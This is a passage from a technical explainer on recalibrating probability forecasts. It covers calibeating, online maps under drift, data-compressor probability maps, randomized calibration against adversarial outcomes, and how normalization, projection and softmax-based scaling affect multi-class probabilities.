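and taking logarithms shows that the combination's total loss exceeds that of the best corrected forecaster by at most 2 ln N. For ten forecasters this is 4.6, or 0.0046 per event over 1,000 events. For five forecasters with eleven numbers each, over 100,000 events, the whole bound is about 0.0014, and nearly all of it comes from learning the bins. *Calibeating Made Simple* proves that the total excess must be at least of the order of ln N + D ln(t/D), so this approach is also the best possible up to constants.

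Exponential weights have a smaller error term than the joint bins but a weaker guarantee, because they are only guaranteed to perform about as well as the best single corrected forecaster. In the example with the two useless forecasters, their Brier score would stay near 0.25. Foster and Hart also analyse an intermediate option, which uses the corrected forecasts as inputs to an online regression. Its guarantee also covers fixed linear combinations of those forecasts, but its error term grows in proportion to N rather than ln N.

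### Why the answers may be miscalibrated

Calibeating limits the Brier score of the answers, but it doesn't make them calibrated. Take again the perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day when it rains every other day, starting with a dry day. The running average gives the answers

0.5, 0, 0.5, 1/3, 0.5, 2/5, 0.5, 3/7, …

and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Every answer of exactly 0.5 comes before a non-event, and every lower answer comes before an event. The running average's Brier score approaches the original forecaster's 0.25, as the guarantee requires, but all of it is calibration term.

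This can matter to someone who acts on the answers. Foster and Hart consider someone who, on the same sequence, bets on the event whenever the answer is at least 0.5 and against it otherwise. That person loses every bet, while always betting the same way would win half.

The example depends on how the answers are binned. After a while nearly all of them lie between 0.45 and 0.5, and a single bin covering that range would have a frequency close to one half. When outcomes are independent, the damage is mostly limited to the first few answers in each bin. For instance, the plain method's second answer in a bin is always 0 or 1, which is another reason to start with pseudo-counts.

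One could treat the answers as a new forecaster and calibeat them too. In the alternating example, a second running average would soon replace 0.5 with 0. But its answers might also be miscalibrated, and Foster and Hart warn that the errors and rounding from successive layers may quickly outweigh the gains. Guaranteeing calibration whatever the outcomes requires some randomness in the answers. Hu and colleagues show that adding one randomized stage after the running averages is enough to calibrate them while keeping the calibeating guarantee.

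## Online maps under drift and against hostile outcomes

A running average gives an outcome from three years ago the same weight as yesterday's. That suits a forecaster whose errors never change, and the guarantee for running averages is only relative to the best fixed correction. If the forecaster or the events change, old outcomes become misleading, and a map that gives them less weight does better.

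### Forgetting old outcomes

The simplest way to forget is to fix the step size. After each outcome y, the stored value a of the bin moves a fraction r of the way towards it:

a ← a + r(y − a).

The running average follows the same formula with r = 1/n, so each new outcome changes it less as n grows. With r fixed at 0.02, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.02, the one before it 0.02 × 0.98, and so on. If the event rate suddenly changes, 36% of the gap between the estimate and the new rate remains after 50 more events in the bin, and 13% after 100.

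The price is that the stored value never settles. For independent events with frequency f, its variance approaches

r²f(1 − f) × (1 + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)⁴ + …) = f(1 − f) × r/(2 − r).

At f = 0.7 and r = 0.02, this is 0.21/99, so forgetting adds about 0.002 to the Brier score for as long as the map runs. An average of 99 outcomes would be equally noisy.

Suppose the bin for forecasts of 0.9 receives 400 events with a frequency of 0.7, followed by 400 with a frequency of 0.5.

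| Answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single number (0.6) | 0.240 |
| Running average | 0.242 |
| Fixed rate of 0.02 | 0.235 |
| True frequency at each moment | 0.230 |

The fixed rate scores below the bin's refinement term of 0.240, which a running average can never do. But if the frequency had stayed at 0.7 throughout, the fixed rate would have scored about 0.001 worse than the running average.

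The best rate depends on the speed of the drift. If the true frequency takes a small random step after each event, with standard deviation σ, noise costs about r·f(1 − f)/2 and lag costs about σ²/(2r). The sum is smallest at

r = σ/√[f(1 − f)].

For f = 0.7, a rate of 0.02 is best when the frequency typically drifts by 6 or 7 percentage points over 50 events. If it drifts a quarter as far, the best rate is 0.005. A new bin should start with a higher rate than either, so it makes sense to use 1/n for the first 50 outcomes and 0.02 after that.

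### Adaptive probability maps in data compressors

Data compressors have used maps of this kind since 2003. The PAQ programs, which Matt Mahoney started, predict a file one bit at a time. If the program gave a bit probability p, encoding that bit takes −log₂ p bits, so the size of the compressed file is essentially the total log loss, and better probabilities make the file smaller.

Mahoney describes the maps in *Data Compression Explained*, under the names *adaptive probability map* and *secondary symbol estimation*. Each map is a table, typically with 32 or 64 entries, that at first returns every prediction unchanged. In ZPAQ, a later program in the PAQ family, the entries sit at log-odds of −15.5, −14.5 and so on up to 15.5. A prediction with log-odds of 2.7 (a probability of 0.94) lies a fifth of the way from the entry at 2.5 to the one at 3.5, so the output is 80% of the lower entry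 plus 20% of the upper one. If these entries hold 0.88 and 0.95, the output is 0.894. When the actual bit arrives, the program moves the nearest entry a fixed fraction of the way towards it, typically about 1% in PAQ programs.

Interpolation removes the jumps at the bin edges of histogram binning. Spacing the entries by log-odds puts more of them near 0 and 1, where log loss is most sensitive. The entries at log-odds of 4.5 and 6.5 correspond to probabilities of 0.989 and 0.9985. Ten equal-width bins would put both in the same bin, but the log loss from a miss is almost three bits higher at the second than at the first.

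Serge Osnach added such a map to PAQ2 in May 2003. The compressed size of the Calgary corpus, a standard collection of test files, fell by 2%, from 716,704 to 702,382 bytes. That September, PAQ3 added interpolation, with 32 entries instead of 64, and reduced the size by another 0.8%. Recalibration probably accounts for only part of these reductions, because the maps usually keep a separate table for each context, such as the preceding byte, and so use information that the stated probability lacks.

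In 2007 Mahoney's PAQ9A introduced a version of the online map that doesn't use a table. It is in effect Platt scaling, with a slope and intercept that start at 1 and 0 and change after every bit. Each pattern of recent bits has its own slope and intercept. Mahoney avoided a table because he thought a model with many free parameters overfits.

### Online Platt scaling

Gupta and Ramdas studied the same idea for recalibrating classifiers and gave it a guarantee. Fitting Platt scaling is logistic regression with the log-odds as the only input, so updating its two constants after every outcome is *online logistic regression*. If p is the corrected forecast, the simplest update is

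a ← a + r(y − p) × logit(original forecast)
b ← b + r(y − p),

which moves both constants in the direction that lowers the latest log loss. Suppose the map starts at a = 1 and b = 0 with r = 0.02, and an event with a forecast of 0.9 fails to happen. Then a falls to 0.960 and b to −0.018. The next 0.9 becomes 0.890, and the next 0.2 becomes 0.206. A single miss at 0.9 has made the map treat the forecaster as slightly overconfident everywhere.

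Gupta and Ramdas use a more elaborate update, the *online Newton step*. It keeps a two-by-two matrix built from past gradients and divides each new step by it, so the constants move less in directions where past outcomes have already pushed them strongly. Its regret here is in log loss, against the best fixed pair with a² + b² ≤ B². If all forecasts lie between 0.01 and 0.99, B is at least 1 and there are at least ten forecasts, the regret after T forecasts is at most

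2(e^B + 10B) ln T + 1,

whatever the outcomes. For the forecaster who said 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, B = 1 is large enough to include the best pair. The bound is then 0.177 per forecast after 1,000 forecasts, more than twice the 0.076 that perfect recalibration would gain in log loss. After 100,000 forecasts it is 0.003.

Refitting both constants to all past data before every forecast gives a worst-case regret that grows in proportion to T. Refitting this often is also slow, so Gupta and Ramdas compare their method with a *windowed* version that refits every few hundred forecasts.

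Logarithmic regret does not guarantee adaptation to drift, because regret is measured against one pair of constants for the entire sequence. The evidence for adaptation comes from simulations. In the main one, each of 6,000 cases has an input x, and the typical x rises steadily from 0 to 24 over the sequence. The chance of the event alternates between 10% and 90% every five units of x. Gupta and Ramdas trained a classifier on the first 1,000 cases, where x was mostly between −5 and 10.

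| Cases | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, recalibrated | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,501–2,000 | 81.2% | 81.7% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3,501–4,000 | 43.1% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 5,501–6,000 | 23.6% | 87.8% | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the forecast and the true probability, which is known because the data are simulated. By the last window, the classifier was giving high probabilities to unlikely events and low ones to likely events. The map learned a negative slope, which reversed the forecasts and brought accuracy close to the 90% that the true probabilities allow. This was partly luck, since in the middle window the classifier's errors had no such simple pattern and the map could do little more than make the forecasts less confident.

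Two other simulations had more ordinary kinds of drift. When the event rate fell gradually from 95% to 5%, recalibration raised accuracy in the last window from 59.4% to 92.8% and cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.05. When the events became almost unpredictable, accuracy rose only from 44.4% to 51.4%, but the calibration error still fell from 0.34 to 0.05.

### Binning the output of the online curve

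A sigmoid with the best two constants can still have the wrong shape. Gupta and Ramdas therefore add a calibeating step, which sorts the outputs of online Platt scaling into ten equal-width bins. Their first variant, *tracking*, predicts the average of past outcomes in the bin. The second, *hedging*, runs a randomized method in each bin.

They tested both on four public data sets: bank marketing, credit-card defaults, customer churn and fetal health. To create drift, they sorted the cases by one characteristic, such as the age of the bank's clients. They trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on the first 1,000 cases, or 626 for fetal health, then ran the recalibration methods on the rest in order.

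Online Platt scaling had the lowest calibration error of the methods without a calibeating step. The windowed version was almost as good on these data and fell well behind only in some simulations. Tracking had the lowest error on every data set, even when Gupta and Ramdas shuffled the cases to remove the drift. The extra binning lost little information, since the refinement term rose by about 0.005 or less in nearly every case.

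The test somewhat favours tracking, because the bins used to measure calibration error have the same width as those used to correct it. But the ranking was the same with widths of 0.05 and 0.2. Online beta scaling, which has a third constant, usually beat online Platt scaling, and tracking improved beta scaling too.

Tracking has no calibration guarantee of its own. Hedging has one, although it did worse in these tests.

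### Why a deterministic forecaster can always fail

A forecaster is deterministic if the past, together with whatever else the forecaster can see, fixes the next forecast completely. Every map so far is of this kind. Suppose an opponent sees each forecast p before choosing the outcome and follows one rule:

y = 1 if p ≤ 0.5, and y = 0 if p > 0.5.

Suppose an event happens exactly when its forecast is 0.5 or less. The observed frequency is then 1 for every forecast value up to 0.5 and 0 for every value above it, so each value differs from its observed frequency by at least 0.5. The expected calibration error is therefore at least 0.5 however long the sequence runs, and the calibration term of the Brier score, which averages the squared differences, is at least 0.25. The refinement term is zero because the forecasts separate the events from the non-events perfectly.

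The opponent need not see the forecast. Knowing the method is enough to work out what it will be.

Less extreme outcomes can also prevent calibration. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) leaves rain to chance but makes the chance depend on the forecast p. The chance is p + ½ when p is at most ½, and 1 − p when p is higher. After forecasts of 0.3 it rains 80% of the time, and after forecasts of 0.7 it rains 30% of the time. No forecast equals the resulting chance of rain, so no forecasting system can be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes was answering a question raised by Philip Dawid, who had shown that a Bayesian forecaster with consistent beliefs must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

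People, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. A confident forecast of a traffic jam may persuade enough drivers to stay at home to prevent it.

### How randomizing restores calibration

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can achieve long-run calibration against a hostile opponent by randomizing the forecasts. The opponent may know the method, all past forecasts and even the probabilities with which the forecaster will choose the next one, but must choose the outcome without seeing which forecast is drawn.

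Gupta and Ramdas use a simple method of this kind, which Foster published in 1999. The version here divides the range from 0 to 1 into B bins of width ε and allows only their midpoints as forecasts. With ten bins, these are 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. This version weights each midpoint's error by how often the forecaster has used that midpoint, which makes the proof short.

1. If the event frequency after some midpoint lies within that midpoint's own bin, or the midpoint is still unused, forecast it.
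2. Otherwise every frequency is outside its bin. The lowest midpoint's frequency must be too high, since it can't be below 0, and the highest midpoint's must be too low. Somewhere in between are two neighbouring midpoints, the lower with too many events and the upper with too few.
3. Measure how many events too many the lower one has and how many too few the upper one has, in both cases relative to the edge between their bins.
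4. Choose between the two at random. The probability of choosing the lower one is proportional to the upper one's shortfall, and the probability of choosing the upper one is proportional to the lower one's excess.

For example, suppose the forecaster has used 0.35 and 0.45 fifty times each, with 25 events after 0.35 and 10 after 0.45. At a rate of 0.4, the edge the two bins share, each forecast would have had 20 events. The excess at 0.35 is 5 and the shortfall at 0.45 is 10, so the forecaster chooses 0.35 with probability 10/15, or 2/3, and 0.45 with probability 1/3.

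To see why this works, add up the squares of all the excesses and shortfalls. If the outcome is y, the number drawn has its event count changed by y − 0.4 relative to the edge. The expected change in the sum of squares is at most

2(y − 0.4) × (⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 10) + (y − 0.4)².

The bracket in the middle is zero, so the opponent's choice of y has no first-order effect. What remains is at most 1. The first step of the method also adds at most 1, so after T forecasts the expected sum of squares is at most T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excesses and shortfalls themselves then add up to at most √(BT) on average. Dividing by T, and allowing half a bin's width for the distance from midpoint to edge, gives

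expected calibration error ≤ ε/2 + √(B/T).

With ten bins, the bound is 0.15 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.06 after 100,000. The random choice is always between the midpoints of neighbouring bins, so it barely changes the forecast when the bins are narrow.

A forecaster can also stay calibrated without randomizing if the definition of calibration is relaxed. The opponent's rule exploits the sharp line at 0.5, which makes forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 count as unrelated. Foster and Hart describe procedures that are *continuously* calibrated, where each forecast counts partly towards several overlapping bins. Errors at 0.499 and 0.501 then largely cancel.

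Foster and Hart prove that calibration against any sequence is equivalent to a guarantee for people who act on the forecasts. Someone who always takes the best action for the stated probability will not wish, in hindsight, that they had taken some other fixed action whenever a particular forecast came up. The guarantee holds for all bounded payoffs at once, up to an error that vanishes over time. A low Brier score does not provide it, and neither did the running averages in the rain example, where a bettor lost every bet.

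A calibrated forecaster may be unable to tell when an event is more or less likely. Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's method on rain records from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012. After about 2,000 forecasts, it predicted 0.35 every time, close to the overall frequency of rain, 0.37.

### Keeping the original forecaster's accuracy

In *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) combined two aims in a task they call *online recalibration*. The new forecasts must be calibrated for any sequence of outcomes, and their average loss may exceed the original forecaster's by at most a small ε.

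Kuleshov and Ermon sort the original forecasts into bins and run a separate randomized calibrator in each. A calibrated forecaster does at least as well as any constant forecast, apart from a small error, and the original forecasts in a narrow bin are nearly constant. So the calibrator in each bin roughly matches or beats the original forecaster there. The possible constant forecasts include the bin's final outcome frequency, so the same argument also leads to calibeating, and Gupta and Ramdas give Kuleshov and Ermon equal credit for the idea.

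The argument requires a proper scoring rule. Suppose every third event happens: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on. A calibrated forecaster without other information ends up forecasting 1/3, with an average absolute error of 4/9. Always forecasting 0 reduces that error to 1/3. Kuleshov and Ermon prove that for any loss that is not proper, there is a required accuracy that no method can achieve, including batch methods.

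In one test of online recalibration, the events were coin tosses, and the original forecaster predicted 0.7 before every event and 0.3 before every non-event. A calibrator that ignored these forecasts always predicted 0.5. The recalibrator, which used them, was well calibrated after about 300 outcomes and learned to predict the events perfectly. Another test used a stream of 3,443 people to predict type 1 diabetes from genetic data. The raw scores were well calibrated only between 0.4 and 0.6. Recalibration made them almost perfectly calibrated, with a squared error within 0.01 of the original's.

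Running a calibrator in every bin slows learning, because each one receives only a fraction of the outcomes. Gupta and Ramdas bound the expected calibration error of their hedging variant by ε/2 + 2/(ε√T), where ε is the bin width and T is the number of forecasts. With ten bins, the bound is 0.25 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.07 after a million.

*Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun, 2023) replaces the many calibrators with one. Its method keeps a list of running errors, one for each number it may forecast and one for its loss relative to the original forecaster. It then chooses each forecast to push the whole list towards zero. The method uses David Blackwell's theorem about repeated games in which each round's result is a list of numbers instead of a single payoff.

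After T forecasts with grid spacing ε, Okoroafor and colleagues' method has calibration error of order ε + 1/√(εT) and excess loss of order ε² + 1/√(εT). For Kuleshov and Ermon's method, both are of order ε + 1/(ε√T). Okoroafor and colleagues estimate that their method needs a few hundred forecasts to bring the excess loss below 0.1 and that Kuleshov and Ermon's needs more than ten thousand, though these estimates leave out constants.

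The spacing also sets a trade-off between excess loss and calibration error. For any x between 1/3 and 2/5, the method can achieve an excess loss of order T^(−x) and a calibration error of order T^(2x−1). At T = 100,000, ignoring constants, both are about 0.02 when x = 1/3. When x = 2/5, the excess loss falls to 0.01, but the calibration error rises to 0.10.

These results compare accuracy with the original forecaster's loss. Calibeating uses a harder target, the refinement term of that loss, which is what remains after subtracting the calibration error. In Foster and Hart's earlier method for reaching this target while staying calibrated, total excess loss and total squared calibration error both grew as D^(2/3)T^(1/3), where D is the number of distinct original forecasts. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) reduces the excess loss for yes-or-no events to order D ln T, the best possible rate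 for calibeating alone, with a total squared calibration error of about √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm uses a fine grid of possible forecasts, spaced about 0.01 apart for T = 100,000. For each grid number, a learner outputs a replacement, such as 0.66 for 0.70. A calibeating method outputs a single forecast that doesn't depend on the grid number. The algorithm mixes the two outputs and draws its forecast from a distribution that the mixed replacement leaves unchanged. The draws then have the same expected loss before and after replacement, so the learners' low regret also applies to the actual forecasts. The mixing weights favour calibeating, so the mixture's total loss is at most a constant above that of the calibeating method, but may be about √T above that of the learners' replacements.

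Rounding to the grid is also random, which keeps the added error small. On a grid of tenths, 0.43 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.43, so the expected squared error rises only by the variance of the rounding, 0.0021. Rounding to tenths this way adds at most 0.0025 to the expected score, even against hostile outcomes.

The new result reduces the excess loss but can weaken the calibration bound. With D = 10 and T = 100,000, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the calibration bound, the total excess loss falls from about 215 to 115, while the squared calibration error rises from 215 to 316. The older calibration bound is lower whenever D is below T^(1/4), which is about 18 here. It is not yet known whether one method can achieve both an excess loss of order D ln T and a squared calibration error of order T^(1/3).

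### Delays and other gaps in the guarantees

All these methods must receive each outcome before making the next forecast. That works for a compressor or a daily rain forecast, but someone forecasting next year's elections may issue hundreds of forecasts before the first result. One remedy is to rotate the forecasts among several copies of a method. If each outcome arrives 99 forecasts late, 100 copies are enough for each copy to receive the outcome of its last forecast before making its next one. The guarantee becomes much weaker, because each copy uses only the outcomes of its own forecasts. For running averages with three distinct forecasts, the bound on the excess Brier score after 100,000 forecasts rises from 0.0004 to 0.0237, the same as for 1,000 forecasts without delay.

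*Calibeating Made Simple* also assumes that the outcomes and the original forecasts are fixed before the first round. They can be the worst possible sequence for the algorithm, but they can't depend on its random draws. The paper's guarantees therefore don't cover events that respond to earlier published forecasts, such as the traffic jam.

Calibration over a whole sequence can hide drift. Suppose a forecaster makes the same number of forecasts in each of two years, and the predicted events happen 80% of the time in the first year and 40% in the second. A forecaster who always says 0.6 is perfectly calibrated over the two years but off by 20 percentage points in each. Gupta and Ramdas suggest using methods that control regret on recent data, but they did not test them.

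Delays can also bias the record. Suppose a group of questions asks "Will this happen within a year?", and half of the events do happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, a quarter of the questions have been answered, all with yes. A running average of the known outcomes would be 1 and would fall to the correct 0.5 only at the end of the year. The forecaster can avoid this bias by leaving early answers out of the average until the deadline has passed for the whole group, though this lengthens the delay.

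## Several outcomes: what dividing by the sum and softmax do to probabilities

So far each forecast has concerned a yes-or-no event, but some forecasts cover more than two outcomes. A football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, and an image classifier may choose among a thousand labels. The forecaster gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add to 1. Recalibrating them one at a time usually changes that total, and the common ways of restoring it can make the forecast worse.

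### One question per outcome

*One-versus-rest* recalibration treats each outcome as a yes-or-no question. In football, one map corrects the probability of a home win, using past home-win forecasts and whether the home team won. A second map does the same for draws and a third for away wins. Any of the methods for yes-or-no events can be used to fit these maps.

With two outcomes, the recalibrated probabilities still add to 1, because a record that changes a "yes" forecast of 0.7 to 0.6 also changes the matching "no" forecast of 0.3 to 0.4. With three or more outcomes, recalibrating each one separately can give probabilities that don't add to 1. Suppose each of three outcomes has the map from the record of 1,000 forecasts, which changes 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3. A forecast of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 then becomes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which add to 1.1.

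Sampling noise is one cause, but the sums can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a forecaster makes only two different forecasts, equally often.

| Forecast | True probabilities | One-versus-rest values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.25, 0.3 | 1.15 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.85 |

Both forecasts give the second outcome a probability of 0.2. It happens 10% of the time after one and 40% after the other, so its map returns 0.25 for both. Each corrected value is exactly how often the outcome happens across all forecasts that gave it the same stated probability. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, call this class-wise calibration (a "class" is one of the possible outcomes) and stress that it is weaker than full calibration, which is defined on all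 the probabilities together.

A map with one bin for each complete forecast would return the true probabilities here, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of outcomes grows. If forecasters round to tenths, there are 66 possible forecasts for three outcomes and 92,378 for ten.

### Dividing by the sum, or moving to the nearest point

When the corrected values don't sum to 1, the usual repair is to divide each by their sum. Suppose the corrected values are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.25 and the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The squared distance from the truth is 0.2² = 0.040. Dividing by 1.2 gives 0.75, 0.042 and 0.208, which raises the squared distance to 0.048. Division lowers the first value by 0.15 even though it was already correct, and lowers the third, which was 0.20 too high, by only 0.04.

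The alternative, *projection*, moves to the nearest point whose entries are non-negative and add to 1. It subtracts the same amount from every value (or adds it, if the sum is below 1), sets anything negative to zero, and chooses the amount so that the result adds to 1. In the example, the second value drops to zero and the other two each lose 0.075, giving 0.825, 0 and 0.175, with a squared distance of only 0.024.

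As with yes-or-no events, the expected Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast, here 0.185. The table also gives the loss for each possible result.

| Values | Squared distance from truth | Loss if first happens | If second | If third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected: 0.90, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 1.775 | 1.375 |
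| Divided: 0.75, 0.042, 0.208 | 0.048 | 0.108 | 1.524 | 1.191 |
| Projected: 0.825, 0, 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 1.711 | 1.361 |

Division does better than projection when either unlikely outcome happens, but it does worse when the favourite wins, which is 90% of the time. Projection lowers the loss in all three columns, and it always does. To prove this, let c be the corrected values, n the nearest point, and t any other point whose entries are non-negative and add to 1. Moving from n a small fraction s of the way towards t gives another such point, and its squared distance from c is

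|c − n|² − 2s(c − n)·(t − n) + s²|t − n|².

Since n is the nearest point, this can't be less than |c − n|², however small s is. The product (c − n)·(t − n) therefore can't be positive. Expanding the distance from c to t then gives

|c − t|² = |c − n|² + |n − t|² − 2(c − n)·(t − n) ≥ |c − n|² + |n − t|².

Let t be the actual result, with 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The left side is the quadratic loss before projection, and |n − t|² is the loss after it. Projection therefore lowers the loss on every event by at least |c − n|², which is about 0.014 in the example. The same bound holds for the expected loss if we take t to be the true probabilities.

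Division has no such guarantee, but it often helps. It is the better choice when the errors are proportional to the values. For example, if the corrected values are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.24 and the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, dividing by 1.2 recovers the true probabilities exactly, while projection leaves a squared distance of 0.002. In the earlier example with sums of 1.15 and 0.85, division lowers the average squared distance from 0.0225 to 0.0204, while projection lowers it to 0.015.

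Noisier values should absorb more of the excess. If the errors are independent, least squares divides the excess in proportion to each value's variance. A frequency f from a bin of fixed size has variance proportional to f(1 − f), so 0.90, 0.05 and 0.25 would become about 0.845, 0.021 and 0.135. The squared distance falls to 0.011, but this weighted version loses the guarantee for every event.

The main drawback of projection is that, like isotonic regression, it can produce false certainty. In the example, an outcome with a true probability of 5% gets a forecast of 0. Requiring every entry to be at least 0.01 avoids this and gives 0.82, 0.01 and 0.17. By the same proof, the expected quadratic loss can't rise, provided that all the true probabilities are at least 0.01.

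Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, use the same shifting and clipping to combine several forecasters. They give each outcome a score based on the forecasters' weighted past performance and their current forecasts, then shift all the scores equally and clip them at zero to get probabilities. With K forecasters, the total Brier score exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln K, and no method can guarantee a smaller excess. For the eight bookmakers in their football data, this bound is 2.08 in total over 8,999 matches.

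### Two ways softmax goes wrong

Neural networks usually compute a score for each outcome and convert the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with *softmax*:

probability of outcome k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j).

Researchers call these scores logits too, because with two outcomes the difference between the scores is the log-odds. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying every score by the same number does. Scores of 1.10 and 0 give 75% and 25%, and doubling them to 2.20 and 0 gives 90% and 10%. The ranking stays the same, so a network can pick the right label as often as before and still be badly overconfident. With more outcomes, doubling the scores is the same as squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares, so 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. Softmax makes the probabilities add to 1, but they are right only if the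 scores have the right scale.

The other mistake is to apply softmax to numbers that are already probabilities, perhaps because one-versus-rest values no longer add to 1. This flattens them, turning 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 into about 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23. If the original probabilities were correct, the expected Brier score rises from 0.185 to 0.380.

Softmax flattens probabilities because they differ by at most 1, so no output can be more than e (about 2.7) times any other. Even a forecast of 1, 0 and 0 becomes 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. With 1,000 outcomes, a probability of 1 becomes less than 0.3%. Taking logarithms first avoids this problem because e^(ln p) = p, so softmax then divides each probability by their sum.

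### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

Softmax with logarithms also gives a family of recalibration maps whose outputs always add to 1. Each map uses the original probabilities p₁, p₂, … to compute a weight for every outcome, then divides the weights by their sum.

| Method | Weight of outcome i | Constants, 10 outcomes | Constants, 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | p_i^a | 1 | 1 |
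| Vector scaling | e^(b_i) × p_i^(v_i) | 20 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | e^(b_i) × Π_j p_j^(M_ij) | 110 | 1,001,000 |

*Temperature scaling* raises every probability to the same power a, which is the same as dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/a before the softmax. A power of 0.5 undoes the doubling above and turns 90% back into 75%. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the outcomes, and it needs little data because it fits only one constant. But it can't correct a forecaster who is overconfident about some outcomes and not others.

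*Vector scaling* gives every outcome its own power and its own multiplier. If a football forecaster gives draws too little probability, a multiplier of 2 for draws changes probabilities of 0.6 for a home win, 0.1 for a draw and 0.3 for an away win into 0.55, 0.18 and 0.27. *Matrix scaling* also lets the probability of one outcome affect the weight of another. If a classifier often mistakes cats for dogs, a positive entry in the row for cats and the column for dogs makes "cat" more likely whenever "dog" has a high probability. Both methods can change which outcome has the highest probability.

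Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) show in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* when the extra constants are justified. Suppose a classifier computes its scores as weighted sums of the inputs, and the inputs for each class follow a normal distribution. If the distributions have different centres but the same spread and correlations, matrix scaling has exactly the right form. If the spreads or correlations differ, the right map also includes squares and products of the log-probabilities, which requires on the order of k³ constants for k classes.

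Ordinary matrix scaling fits many constants, so it can overfit a small calibration set. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes, it raised one network's log loss by 29, while a single constant would have lowered it by 0.96. *Structured matrix scaling* limits this overfitting in three steps.

1. Apply temperature scaling, so that the scores of confident and cautious models have a similar scale.
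2. Start from a matrix that leaves the forecast unchanged, and add adjustments to the diagonal, to the other entries and to the multipliers.
3. Fit all the adjustments by minimizing log loss plus a penalty on the size of each group. The penalty grows with the number of constants in the group and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

With little data, the penalties keep the adjustments near zero and the method reduces to temperature scaling, but it approaches full matrix scaling as the data grows. Across 1,365 experiments on tabular data, the method lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0046. Temperature scaling lowered it by 0.0024, and matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 0.0018.

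*Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) limits the probabilities themselves, using a lowest and a highest allowed value learned from the calibration set. With limits of 0.04 and 0.75, a forecast of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 becomes 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075. The first value is capped at 0.75, and the other two share the remaining 0.25 in their original ratio. Softmax gives the probabilities that maximize the average score plus the temperature times the entropy, −Σ p ln p, and the bounded version adds the limits to that problem. Replacing the entropy term with −½Σp² would give the projection instead. Entropy rises very steeply as a probability moves away from zero, so softmax never returns an exact zero, while projection often does.

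### Should the corrected values add to 1?

Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-Based Binning*, argue against rescaling the class probabilities to sum to one. They see no reason to require this once one-versus-rest has split the task into a separate problem for each class. Dividing by the sum "partially undoes the per-class calibration effect" and doesn't change which class ranks first. It also turns the few output values of histogram binning into a continuous range, which makes the calibration error hard to measure.

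The example with sums of 1.15 and 0.85 supports their argument. Before normalization, every value matches its observed frequency. Projection changes the values to 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55 for the second, so all six now differ from the observed frequencies by 5 or 10 percentage points. Yet the Brier score improves by 0.0075. A sum of 1.15 is a sign that at least one value is too high, and by correcting for the sums, projection gives the second outcome different probabilities in two cases that its own map had merged. Normalizing helps someone who must choose among all three outcomes, but someone who cares only about the first is better off with the original values, which were exactly right for it.

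Arad and Rosset object that numbers which don't add to 1 conflict with the purpose of calibration, which is to let people trust the stated probabilities. To fix this, they take the division into account while fitting the map, instead of dividing afterwards.

Like Patel and colleagues, they start by pooling the classes and fitting one map for all of them. With 1,000 classes and 10,000 calibration images, a separate map for each class has only about ten images of that class to learn from, while a shared map has all 10,000. Patel and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images. Separate isotonic maps raised the calibration error of the top prediction from 0.036 to 0.126, while one shared map lowered it to 0.021. But pooling assumes that the classifier is equally overconfident about every class.

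A small example shows why it helps to fit the map with the division in mind. Suppose there are three outcomes and half of the forecasts are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which match the true probabilities. The other half are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A pooled isotonic map sends 0.6 to the average frequency of 0.55, sends 0.4 to 0.5, and leaves 0.2 and 0 unchanged. After division, the first forecast becomes 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the second becomes 0.52, 0.48 and 0, so both are slightly off. A different map could send both 0.6 and 0.4 to 1, 0.2 to 1/3, and 0 to 0. This map also never decreases as the forecast rises, and dividing its outputs by their sum gives the true probabilities in both cases.

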